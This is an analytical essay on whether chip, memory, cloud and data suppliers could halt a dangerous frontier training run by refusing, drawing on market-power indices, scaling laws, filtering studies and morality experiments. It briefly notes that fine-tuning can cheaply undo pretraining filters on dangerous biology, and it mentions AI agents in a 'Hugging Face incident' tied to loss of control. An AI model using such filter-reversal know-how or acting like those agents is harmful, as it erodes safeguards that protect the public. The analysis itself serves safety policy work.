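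In the invented case, four suppliers have 700 megawatts and the run needs 400. Without A, the others have 450 megawatts, so A's index is 450/400, or 1.125. D's is 600/400, or 1.5. A and D are therefore each redundant on their own. B and C have a joint index of 350/400, or 0.875, so together they could stop the run. A's rivals have only 50 megawatts more than the run needs, so a fire at one of their data centres could make A pivotal.

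The residual supply index is easy to calculate, but its inputs are hard to establish. CAISO's *Analysis of Structural System-Level* competition found that California's electricity market was probably uncompetitive in 55 hours of 2018. CAISO's market monitors had found many more such hours, mainly because they counted supply and demand differently. Grid operators can meter their power stations, but outsiders have no comparable record of idle AI chips. In *What Does the Evidence Really Say about the Residual Supply Index?*, Arnedillo also questions whether the index predicts how far prices rise above costs. That matters less here because the supplier mainly wants to know whether others could fill the order.

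In a shortage, when customers want more chips than all the factories can make, every supplier's index is below 1, even that of a firm with 1% of the market. If that firm refuses, some order will go unfilled, but not necessarily the one for the dangerous run. So it makes sense to calculate the index twice, once for the whole market's demand and once for what the run needs.

### Counting relationships instead of capacity

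Cen and colleagues' map of the AI industry is a natural place to look for pivotal firms. They started with 36 model developers, searched Google month by month for news of the developers' deals, and had a language model extract the relationships from each document twice. They checked 50 relationships by hand, and 45 were right in every detail they looked at. One had the wrong status, and they couldn't check the other four because the sources were unavailable.

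Cen and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each company's share of the relationships and adding up the results. The reciprocal of that sum is the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated. It is about 18 for computing and hardware, although 740 companies are active in that area. It is 28 for models and 38 for data. They conclude that concentration has been rising, and two of their measures support this. But the number of equivalent companies has also risen, which taken alone would mean that concentration has fallen.

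Cen and colleagues also looked for chokepoints by dividing the network into communities of closely linked firms and counting each firm's partners outside its own community. In computing and hardware, Nvidia has 165 such partners and AMD has 48. TSMC comes eighth with 27, although it is much harder to replace than AMD, because a factory with a few very large customers has few partners, however much those customers depend on it. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

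Private deals are a more serious gap, because firms rarely publish how much capacity they have reserved. Anthropic's prospectus was an exception. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used the prospectus to list sums, dates and exit rights for eight named suppliers, but noted that the prospectus also mentions deals it doesn't describe. Judging whether a rival could step in requires this kind of detail for each layer of the supply chain.

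### Lithography, wafers and packaging

ASML is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that manufacturers use to print the finest circuits. Memory makers need them too, and S&P Global (2026) links an investment in EUV by the Korean company SK hynix to competition over memory for AI. Nobody could replace ASML within the time it takes to plan a training run. But a refusal by ASML would take effect slowly, because chip factories could keep using the machines they own until they ran short of parts. It would also affect everyone who buys advanced chips, including phone makers. ASML has its own interest in AI development as well, since it invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral AI in 2025 for about 11% of the company and a seat on a committee that advises on strategy, according to Cen and colleagues.

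TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into processors, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The vendor Introl's *The Custom Silicon Inflection Point* describes one generation of TSMC's production lines as full, with demand about three times supply. However, Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025. If wafers ran slightly short, these designers could probably outbid the makers of phones and laptops.

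They have no such reserve in *advanced packaging*, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Almost all high-end AI chips use TSMC's packaging process, and the same four designers took more than 90% of its capacity in 2025. TSMC is expanding that capacity fast. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, nearly twice the level of a year earlier, and at 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026.

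A designer that lost TSMC couldn't send its plans to another factory, because engineers fit each chip to one manufacturer's process. Redesigning and testing the chip would probably take more than a year. The designer could keep selling chips already in production for a while. Epoch AI assumes that manufacturers finish the wafers 8 to 14 weeks before the chips are sold. Nvidia also held $8.8 billion of finished products in January 2026, valued at production cost.

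### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip needs stacks of fast memory beside the processor, called *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM). Only three companies make it in large quantities. Notebookcheck reports estimates that SK hynix has more than half the market, and Samsung and the American company Micron about a quarter each. SK hynix sold out its 2026 capacity in advance, and IntuitionLabs reports that all three companies describe their 2026 output as effectively committed. In February, however, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecast that supply and demand would converge, because customers had built up stocks and upgrades to new chips were late.

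A few months later, a technical problem caused one of the three to fall behind. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that SK hynix had postponed mass production of the newest memory, HBM4, to the third quarter and moved capacity to ordinary memory. Samsung, which had passed its customers' tests first, raised its shipments and gained market share. Micron's share changed little because it was still mostly making the previous generation. Only one of the two competitors was ready to step in, and its gain in market share doesn't show that it replaced everything SK hynix failed to ship.

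Memory makers can produce more HBM by converting lines that make ordinary memory, according to Jishnu and Ansari's *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (2026). But Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends* estimates that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit than ordinary memory does. New factories take longer than conversion, and Borecraft expects Micron's next one in 2027 at the earliest and Samsung's in 2028. Buyers of ordinary computers pay part of the cost of converting lines. S&P Global reported that analysts expected SK hynix's average price for conventional memory to rise by 265% in 2026.

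### Chip designers, and a developer with four kinds of chip

Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia is harder to replace because researchers write programs for its chips with CUDA, a software system it has been improving since 2006. Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon’s big AI investment* describes how that head start makes it difficult for others to compete. OpenAI still uses mostly Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, although CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's own chip.

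Anthropic is much less dependent on any one designer. It uses Google's TPU chips, Amazon's Trainium chips, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. It prepared for this over several years. Semafor reports that not long after Anthropic was founded in 2021, Amazon's engineers lent it an early Trainium chip for a weekend, and an Anthropic employee found a flaw in the accompanying software before the weekend was over. With this experience, Anthropic could probably switch faster than a developer that had used only one kind of chip.

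Its contracts give a rough idea of how much each supplier matters. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five compute deals with the largest stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. The table below spreads each deal evenly over its term, except SpaceXAI's, which is at its full monthly rate. (SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's company.)

| Supplier | Cost per year ($ billion) | Share of the total left without it |
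|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 37.2 | 64% |
| Broadcom | 32.2 | 69% |
| Google | 15.6 | 85% |
| Amazon | 11.0 | 89% |
| Microsoft | 6.8 | 93% |

Spending doesn't reliably show which machines a training run depends on. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training and cloud provider" for its most important work, but Amazon ranks fourth in the table.

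The suppliers also rely on some of the same companies. Broadcom leases Google-designed TPUs to Anthropic, so if Google withdrew the design as well as its own machines, just over half of the total would remain. TSMC makes the main chips for all four designers, and the same three companies supply the memory. So although using four kinds of chip protects Anthropic against a refusal by Nvidia, it gives almost no protection against a refusal by TSMC.

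### Cloud capacity and the developer's own reserve

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Smaller companies such as Lambda and Nscale also rent out chips, and Anthropic has agreed to buy roughly $41 billion of capacity from Lambda and up to $45 billion from Nscale.

A very large run may need many chips close together, which narrows the choice of suppliers. But no company has had the largest site for long. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power in one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024 and had passed between companies such as SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. (Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing power of the current leader.) A company that rents out a uniquely large data centre may therefore be pivotal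 for a few months and then have several competitors.

New capacity still takes a long time to arrange. Anthropic buys it 12 to 18 months ahead, and pays more per unit for short-term capacity when demand exceeds supply. From early 2027, either side can end Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI could withdraw much faster than Anthropic could normally buy a replacement.

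But a developer can also move chips from serving customers to training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 66% of its computing budget on training, research and internal use, and at most 27% on serving customers. It already moves chips between these uses. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic trained models in the evenings on some of the chips that served users by day. If SpaceXAI left, the remaining 64% would almost cover everything Anthropic now spends on training, research and internal use, and one frontier run is only part of that. So Anthropic could probably finish the run after losing any one supplier in the table, if it accepted worse service for customers and fewer experiments. This assumes that the run works on the remaining machines.

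### Which suppliers are pivotal

If suppliers are selling everything they can make and this exactly meets demand, a firm's index is 1 minus its market share. The last column below shows how large total supply would have to be, relative to demand, for the firm to be redundant. This is a check on the estimate, because if the figure is low, a small error about spare capacity could change whether the firm counts as redundant.

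| Firm left out | Index in a fully used market | Supply at which it becomes redundant |
|---|---|---|
| ASML (new EUV machines) | 0 | Never |
| TSMC (advanced wafers) | About 0.1 | About 1,000% of demand |
| Nvidia (AI computing power) | Below 0.4 | More than 250% |
| SK hynix (HBM) | Below 0.5 | More than 200% |
| Samsung or Micron (HBM) | About 0.75 | About 133% |
| One of the five big cloud owners, on average | About 0.86 | About 116% |

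ASML and TSMC are almost certainly pivotal for the supply of new AI chips, though TSMC's index for wafers depends on which other customers would give up wafers. If TSMC refused only AI chips and its rivals used all of their 10% of the world's wafers to replace them, the index would be 10/12, or 0.83. Epoch AI allows for a TSMC share between 85% and 95%, which gives an index from 1.25 down to 0.42. Packaging strengthens the case that TSMC is pivotal, because AI already uses nearly all packaging capacity and TSMC provides most of it. SK hynix is probably pivotal too. For Samsung, Micron and the cloud owners, a modest amount of hidden spare capacity would change the answer.

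These answers are for the whole market, and the index can be far higher for a single training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. If a run needed a million of them and all five big cloud owners refused, the other owners would still have nearly 6 million, an index of almost 6. They would have to take most of those chips away from existing users, so fewer are actually available, but nobody outside the companies can say how many.

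Chip makers have even less power over a run on machines that data centres have already installed, because a company like TSMC can't take back the chips it made last year. It can affect next year's run, but it sells to designers and may not know which developer will get a particular chip. To keep new chips from Anthropic, it would probably have to cut off several designers, along with their harmless customers. The suppliers that are hardest to replace therefore often can't easily refuse one dangerous run, while a cloud operator can easily single out the run but is much easier to replace.

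### When others replace only part of what is missing

A refusal can reduce the amount of computing power in use even if it doesn't stop the training run. Economists calculate the size of the reduction from two *elasticities*. The elasticity of demand, *Ed*, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of rivals' supply, *Es*, is the percentage by which rivals increase their output in response to the same price rise.

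Suppose a firm withdraws *q* units from a much larger market of *Q* units, and the price rises by a fraction *x*. Buyers then take *Ed* × *x* × *Q* fewer units, and rivals supply about *Es* × *x* × *Q* more. The two changes together have to close the gap, so *q* = (*Ed* + *Es*) × *x* × *Q*. Total supply falls only by what buyers give up:

fall in total supply = *q* × *Ed* / (*Es* + *Ed*)

If the elasticity of demand (*Ed*) is 0.5 and the elasticity of supply (*Es*) is 1.5, rivals replace three quarters of the capacity that a supplier withdraws. When D takes 100 megawatts out of a market of 2,000, the price rises by 2.5%. Rivals then add 75 megawatts, and buyers use 25 megawatts less than before.

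These elasticities are illustrative, and the real ones surely change with time. While memory factories are full and new ones are years away, rivals can add little. If *Es* is only 0.1, rivals leave about 83% of the withdrawn supply unreplaced. But if buyers also barely react to the price, so that *Ed* is 0.1 too, rivals replace half of it and the price rises by 25%. Rivals can add much more once they have time to build. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPU computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

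The formula applies only if D takes its machines off the market. If D turns the developer away and rents the machines to a hospital instead, total supply stays the same. The hospital no longer needs the machines it would have rented elsewhere, and the developer may be able to get those. Refusing this way costs D the least money but is also the least effective. Long contracts and incompatible software may slow the exchange, but D's refusal would have no effect without that delay.

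Even a fall in total supply may not affect the dangerous run, because the buyers least willing to pay would go without. A 2.5% price rise would add $75 million to a developer's $3 billion computing bill. By comparison, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The 25-megawatt shortfall would more likely fall on start-ups and universities. That might slow AI research overall, but it would do little to make the dangerous run safer.

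### Delaying a run or making it dearer

Making a training run more expensive is not enough to stop it, and for a rich developer the delay may matter more than the extra cost. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If a firm with a share *s* of those sales withdrew and its rivals kept growing at that pace, total sales would return to their old level after ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln 2.5 years. That is just under four months for a firm with 25% of sales, and a year for one with 60%.

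Nvidia's competitors might recover faster than this, since they could buy the packaging and memory that Nvidia no longer needed. If TSMC withdrew, they would have almost no packaging to buy, and their growth would stall too. The estimate is therefore most useful for cloud operators and smaller chip suppliers.

D's refusal may be worth more than the earnings it gives up, even if it only delays the run. Suppose the developer wants all 700 megawatts, and D, which has a seventh of them, takes its machines off the market. If the developer waits for equivalent capacity, and the other suppliers grow at the same rate as chip sales, the run starts about two months late. If we scale down the six-month delay in the earlier example, two months would be worth $200 million in reduced harm minus $33 million in postponed benefits, or $167 million. That is more than three times the $50 million D would earn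 by supplying. But if there is only a one in four chance that the developer uses the time for safety work, the delay is worth about $17 million, which is less than D would give up.

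## What happens to a model when data suppliers withhold their data

A publisher that refuses may take away almost nothing, because the developer can keep the copies it already has, whereas a cloud operator that refuses takes its machines out of the developer's reach. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, call data "nonrival", meaning that many firms can use the same data at once. The residual supply index therefore fits data badly, as selling a text to one customer leaves just as much for the next. A data supplier is replaceable if the developer already has a copy of its data, or if the model could learn the same thing from other text.

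Copying also makes the timing of a refusal important. In a *data strike*, people withhold data to put pressure on a technology company. *Data Leverage* (2020) notes that the effect of these strikes depends on how far regulation can force companies to delete or regularly retrain models that learned from the data. Without such a rule, a publisher that ends its licence withholds only its future articles. It could ask for a contract that requires deletion, but few developers would agree to this for one publisher, because nobody can reliably remove one archive from a finished model and the developer would have to train again from the start.

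### What a small share of the text is worth

Suppose the supplier refuses before the developer has a copy. Researchers can estimate the damage with a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the error in predicting text (the *loss*), *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and *D* is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *E* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. Only the last term depends on the data, and it shrinks more and more slowly as *D* grows.

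In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their training runs and reported a value of 0.28 for β. With that value, losing 5% of the data increases the last term by about 1.4% (0.95^−0.28 ≈ 1.014). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's fitting procedure had stopped too early, and re-estimated β at 0.366. The same loss of data then increases the term by about 1.9%, so losing a small supplier still has very little effect.

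| Share of data withheld | Rise in the data term if β = 0.28 | Rise if β = 0.366 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 29% |
| 90% | 91% | 132% |

The effect on the total loss is smaller still. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. The re-estimated formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for such a model, and the data term contributes only 0.075 of that. Withholding 5% of the text would raise the total loss by less than 0.1%, and withholding half would raise it by about 1.1%. The developer could offset the 5% cut by making the model about 5% larger. Training would take about the same amount of computing, which is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens.

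*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes Hoffmann's approach as still widely used, but *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the same formula to several collections of text and found that the exponents depended on the text. The formula also counts tokens but doesn't account for their subject, which is a bigger problem here. It is suited to estimating the effect of losing a random 5% of the text, but a real supplier's archive may cover subjects that little else in the training data covers.

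### Simulated data strikes

In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes by users of a film recommendation system. They took a million ratings by 6,040 people, deleted all the ratings of a randomly chosen group, retrained the system, and checked how well it picked out films that people had liked. When 30% of users went on strike, the system lost about half of its advantage over one that recommends the same films to everybody.

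Much of that loss fell on the strikers, who now got generic recommendations. For everyone else, the advantage shrank by 25.4%. In a dataset 20 times larger, the same percentage of strikers reduced the others' advantage by only 4.2%, probably because more of the remaining users had similar tastes. The effect on non-strikers is the closer comparison for a language model, since a publisher that withholds its archive doesn't make the model any worse at serving that publisher in particular.

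Strikers with something in common had a more concentrated effect. When half of the horror fans withheld their ratings, recommendations worsened about seven times as much for the remaining horror fans as for other users, although both changes were small.

Vincent and Hecht later simulated two companies competing on four tasks, which included recognising images and detecting abusive comments. With data from 20% of users, the smaller company got at least 80% of the way from a basic level of performance to the best one. The same result applies to a large company that has lost four-fifths of its data, so a strike would have to be enormous to do it serious harm.

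### Training without the sites that opt out

Websites can post instructions telling *crawlers*, the programs that collect web pages, not to collect theirs. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what happens if a developer obeys these instructions. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that, in January 2025, barred at least one of the AI crawlers on the study's list. This cut the number of tokens by 8%. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full collection and the other using the reduced one.

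Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5, and the one trained without the opted-out data averaged 42.8. When Fan and colleagues also removed data from 1,158 news publishers, a third model averaged 42.6. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so other pages replaced the removed ones, as they would for any developer with enough other text.

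Republishing helps explain why so little changed. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with The New York Times, and 0.267% still did after the opt-outs. Some of those remaining were copies on blogs that didn't block crawlers. A newspaper's articles can therefore end up in the training data even if it refuses to supply them.

Medicine was a partial exception. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and continued training it with and without the blocked medical sites. Including those sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0 and on a test of health and science facts from 44.5 to 46.9. But with much less training, including them lowered the research score slightly, from 57.4 to 57.0, so the evidence for a medical gap is not strong. These models are also tiny compared with frontier models. Larger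 models memorise more of their training data and might lose more when some of it is withheld.

### Removing one dangerous subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed a similar share of the text but chose it by subject. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then tested the models on *proxy knowledge*, facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons.

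| | Fan and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they removed | Sites that opted out | Text with terms from dangerous biology |
| Share removed | 8% of tokens | 8.4% of documents |
| General score, before and after | 42.5, 42.8 | 56.1, 55.5 |
| Specialist score, with and without the text | 63.0, 61.4 | 39.7, 29.9 |

The specialist tests differ, so only the changes in score are worth comparing. Guessing would get 25% of the biology questions right, and the filter removed about two-thirds of the model's score above that level while barely changing its general score.

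Later experiments found that this effect grows with the size of the model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed medical documents from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. When they instead removed individual medical words and phrases wherever these appeared, the fraction fell to less than 1/7,000.

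Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in models trained on protein sequences. They compared models trained with and without viral proteins. As both kinds grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they improved almost equally at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins. On viral proteins, the models trained without them improved only 36% as much as the others.

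In the film experiments, by contrast, a larger dataset made each group of strikers less important. This is probably because other people with the same tastes remained in the dataset, whereas these filters tried to remove a whole subject from every source at once and left little that could replace it.

But anyone who has both the model and the missing data can undo the effect cheaply by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a small, selected set of data. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's lost ability with less than $80 of computing, and estimated that reversing O'Brien's filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that getting good data would be the harder part, since the dataset they used and its accompanying tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. Their filtered models could also answer questions about dangerous biology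 when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A laboratory that withholds hazardous results from training but posts them online may therefore do little to keep them from a model that can search the web.

A developer can make relearning harder in ways that a supplier can't. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data for a model with a billion parameters and also trained the model to predict such text badly. Matching an unfiltered model then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it would have after filtering alone.

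### When one supplier matters

These experiments measure how much a whole subject matters to a model, but one supplier rarely controls all the data on it. O'Brien's filter worked as though every source of documents about dangerous biology had refused together. Suppose five publishers have reported the same hazardous finding, and four of them each have an independent 10% chance of withholding it. The fifth publisher's refusal keeps the finding out of the training data only if the other four also withhold it, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

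A laboratory with the only records of an unpublished experiment is in a very different position. Its records might be a millionth of the training data and have no measurable effect on the model's general ability, yet the model may have no other way to learn what is in them. The laboratory is then redundant for the training run but pivotal for one dangerous capability. (A very able model might still work out the missing facts from neighbouring science, which experiments on models this small can't rule out.)

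The supplier should therefore consider licensing its ordinary papers and holding back only the few that would help somebody build a weapon. That would probably cost it little, so even a weak duty would require it.

A supplier could also make its licence conditional on the developer filtering out data on the same subject from other sources. O'Brien's filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, so the added computing is a poor reason to decline. Not every developer already filters by subject in this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, but leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

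Withholding data works better against some dangers than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some kinds of data contribute disproportionately to dangerous capabilities, but that filtering seems less effective against narrow behaviours than against broad areas of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise scientific facts but not tendencies such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. A biology publisher may therefore reduce the risk of misuse by withholding its data, but it can do much less about loss of control. For example, the AI agents in the Hugging Face incident presumably relied on general skill with software, which no single archive provides.

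### Vendors that make data to order

Unlike a publisher's work, which a developer may already have copied, the work of data vendors such as Scale AI and Mercor is unavailable until they deliver it. Their workers, who include programmers, doctors and scientists, write examples and tests for a model and grade its answers. If a vendor refuses, its new work stops at once. Whether that slows the developer depends on how quickly it can hire another vendor.

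Scale AI's experience in 2025 suggests that large developers can quickly replace even a leading vendor of general data labelling. In June of that year, Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale for about $14 billion. Google and OpenAI, which compete with Meta, moved their work away from Scale, though OpenAI had started before the deal. Both continued to release new models.

Google and OpenAI's departure is only partly comparable to a refusal, because they chose to leave and could plan the change. A vendor that refused mid-project would give them less time. Their departure also doesn't show that the replacement data was equally good.

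Expert data may be harder to replace, but the scarce input is the experts. If they are contractors and a vendor turns down a project, they may do the work for a competitor instead. When only a few dozen people have the relevant knowledge, their refusals could matter more than the vendor's, because a competitor would have to recruit from the same group.

Vendors may have more power over testing than over training. *a short guide to data strikes* suggests that withholding evaluation data might be especially powerful in the short term. A developer without good tests would struggle to tell whether its latest changes had helped. But withholding tests is risky for a vendor worried about catastrophe, because experts also write the tests that reveal whether a model has dangerous abilities. Such a vendor would do better to refuse to write training examples on a hazardous subject and keep supplying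 the tests, under a contract that forbids the developer to train on them.

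## Experiments on the excuse that someone else will do it

A joint refusal lasts only if each supplier keeps refusing even when it believes others are willing to sell. Economists have set up small versions of this situation by offering people money to do harm that someone else might do anyway. Most participants were students and the sums were small, but a mouse actually died or a charity actually lost a donation.

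### The mouse experiment and repeated offers

In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people €10 to have a healthy young mouse gassed. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports that 45.9% of those who decided alone took the money, compared with 75.9% of those who traded in a market. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, so every refusal saved one.

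In the simplest market that Falk and Szech tested, one buyer and one seller bargained over €20, and a mouse died if they agreed on a split. The researchers concluded that markets lower moral values, but their result is weak evidence about replaceable suppliers because either trader could save the mouse by refusing.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, also noticed that the comparison mixed the effect of trading with the effect of having repeated chances. People who decided alone chose once, while traders had ten rounds and counted as willing to kill if they accepted €10 or less in any of them. So Bartling and colleagues ran a new experiment in which two people could share 20 Swiss francs, but only by cancelling a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery. In some sessions the two bargained, and in others one of them decided alone. The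 table gives the share of people who accepted 10 francs or less at least once.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decided | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargained | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The rise from 41.2% to 74.5% closely matches the result of the mouse experiment. But bargaining made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same. Part of the effect of repetition comes from counting each person's most selfish round. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, both ten-round figures were about 57%, still well above 41%.

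Ziegler and colleagues also gave both groups the same number of rounds, and did find a market effect. Over four rounds, 89% of traders cancelled a donation at least once for no more than its value, compared with 59% of people deciding alone. In the first round the figures were 62% and 49%, a difference that was only weakly significant. It is therefore still unsettled whether markets in themselves erode morals.

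Repetition matters to suppliers in any case, because a developer can ask again before every new training run, and a supplier has to refuse every time to stay uninvolved. If a supplier has a 90% chance of refusing each of ten offers, and the decisions are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of refusing all ten.

### Eight people and eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested the replacement excuse more directly. Of their 252 participants, 124 each decided alone whether one mouse would be killed. The other 128 were in groups of eight, each responsible for eight mice. Anyone who agreed to the killing got €10. If even one member of a group agreed, all eight of its mice died. The members chose at the same time and couldn't talk to each other.

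Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% chose to kill, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. The difference is just significant at the usual 5% level. It may understate the effect of being replaceable, because people in groups had eight mice at stake instead of one. All the mice in every group were killed.

After choosing, each group member estimated the chance that the other seven had all refused, which is the chance that their own refusal would have saved the mice. People who gave lower estimates were much more likely to have taken the money. Falk and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let *c* be how bad a person would feel about the deaths, measured in multiples of the value of €10, and let *p* be the chance that their refusal would save the mice.

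- Taking the money is worth 1 − *c*.
- Refusing is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*, because the mice may die anyway.

A person who weighs only these consequences takes the money if *c* is at most 1/*p*. If *p* is 10%, only someone who minds the deaths more than ten times as much as losing €10 will refuse. The earlier calculation of a supplier's expected effect uses the same reasoning. Some people didn't follow it, since 17.9% of those who were certain that they couldn't save the mice still refused.

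Most participants greatly overestimated the chance that all seven others in their group would refuse. With 41.4% of people refusing, that chance is 0.414⁷, or about 0.2%, but a quarter of the group members put it above 35%. Falk and colleagues estimate that if people learned the true odds, nearly everyone who weighs consequences would take the money.

Smaller groups might save the mice more often. If the same people decided in threes, the model has three equilibria, with 14%, 66% or 86% choosing to kill. At the lowest, all three refuse about 64% of the time, so the mice usually survive. The middle one is a tipping point, and behaviour moves towards 14% if people expect less killing than that and towards 86% if they expect more. This extrapolates from groups of eight, but it suggests that refusal could last among a few suppliers who start out trusting each other.

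### What people do after somebody else has given in

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer. People deciding alone could take €10 or have €15 donated, and 39.7% took the money. In groups of eight, where the whole €120 donation was lost if anyone took the money, 58.3% took it. In a second round that the groups had not expected, the share taking the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

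Falk and colleagues tested whether selfish participants exaggerated how selfish others would be. They asked 87 observers who had no part in the decision to predict it, and paid them for accuracy. The observers' average estimate of the chance of being pivotal was about the same as the participants', so self-serving estimates probably don't explain much.

In another version, the members of each of 30 groups chose one after another, and each person saw the earlier choices in their group. While the donation was still intact, 28 of 87 people took the money. Once somebody had destroyed it, 145 of the 153 people who followed did. Two of the 30 groups kept their donation.

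The 145 are poor evidence of moral decline, because by then taking €10 harmed nobody. The people first in line are better evidence. In the first round, 43.3% of them took the money, about the same share as among people deciding alone. Fifteen of the 17 who refused then saw someone behind them destroy the donation. In the second round, 76.7% of those going first took the money. A supplier that refuses a contract early and then sees a rival sign it may well accept the next one.

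These groups were unusually fragile because a single selfish choice caused all the damage, whereas a training run often needs several suppliers. In the invented case of four suppliers and a 400-megawatt run, suppose each firm independently has a 58.6% chance of supplying, equal to the share of people in the groups who chose to kill. The run would then get enough power 57% of the time, compared with 97% if any one supplier were enough. The shift in behaviour still matters, because at 46%, the share who chose to kill when deciding alone, the run would get enough power only 38% of the time.

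### A market where any trader can serve everyone

Ziegler and colleagues put five buyers and five sellers in a market where each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. The first trade earned the buyer and seller €3.80 between them, and later trades earned less, down to €0.20 for the last ones. The researchers compared three sets of rules that differed in how much one person could trade.

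The second row of the table gives the residual supply index for a single seller. In the first two markets the index is below 1, so a seller who stayed out reduced the number of possible trades. In the third, the other four sellers could have supplied the whole market four times over.

| | One unit each | Three units each | No individual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most units the market could trade | 5 | 15 | 15 |
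| Index for one seller | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Share of possible trades made | 75.5% | 78.3% | 99% |
| Traders who attempted the €0.20 trades | 16% | 32% | 83% |

Some of the gap in the last row comes from the rules. By the time only the €0.20 trades were left, many people in the limited markets had used up their allowance and couldn't attempt them. The volume of trade is a fairer comparison, and it also shows a clear difference. More strikingly, only 9% of the participants in the unlimited market would cancel a donation for €0.20 when they decided alone, outside the market.

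Ziegler and colleagues tested whether a few callous traders did most of the trading while everyone else stayed out. They formed groups of people who all cared about the donations to a similar, middling degree, and told them so. These groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades. In the original unlimited market, 72% of the more scrupulous half also tried to make the least profitable trades.

The best evidence that the excuse changed behaviour comes from an experiment that varied what traders believed others would do. All the traders had the same rules, with no individual limits. Just before one of the last trades, the researchers showed some of them figures from an earlier session in which many people had tried to trade, and showed the rest figures from a session in which nobody had. The first group expected about seven of the nine others to try to trade, and the second expected fewer than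 four. Among the people who could make the first offers, 70% of the first group tried to trade and 44% of the second did. So expecting to be replaceable made people more willing to do harm, rather than only giving them an excuse afterwards.

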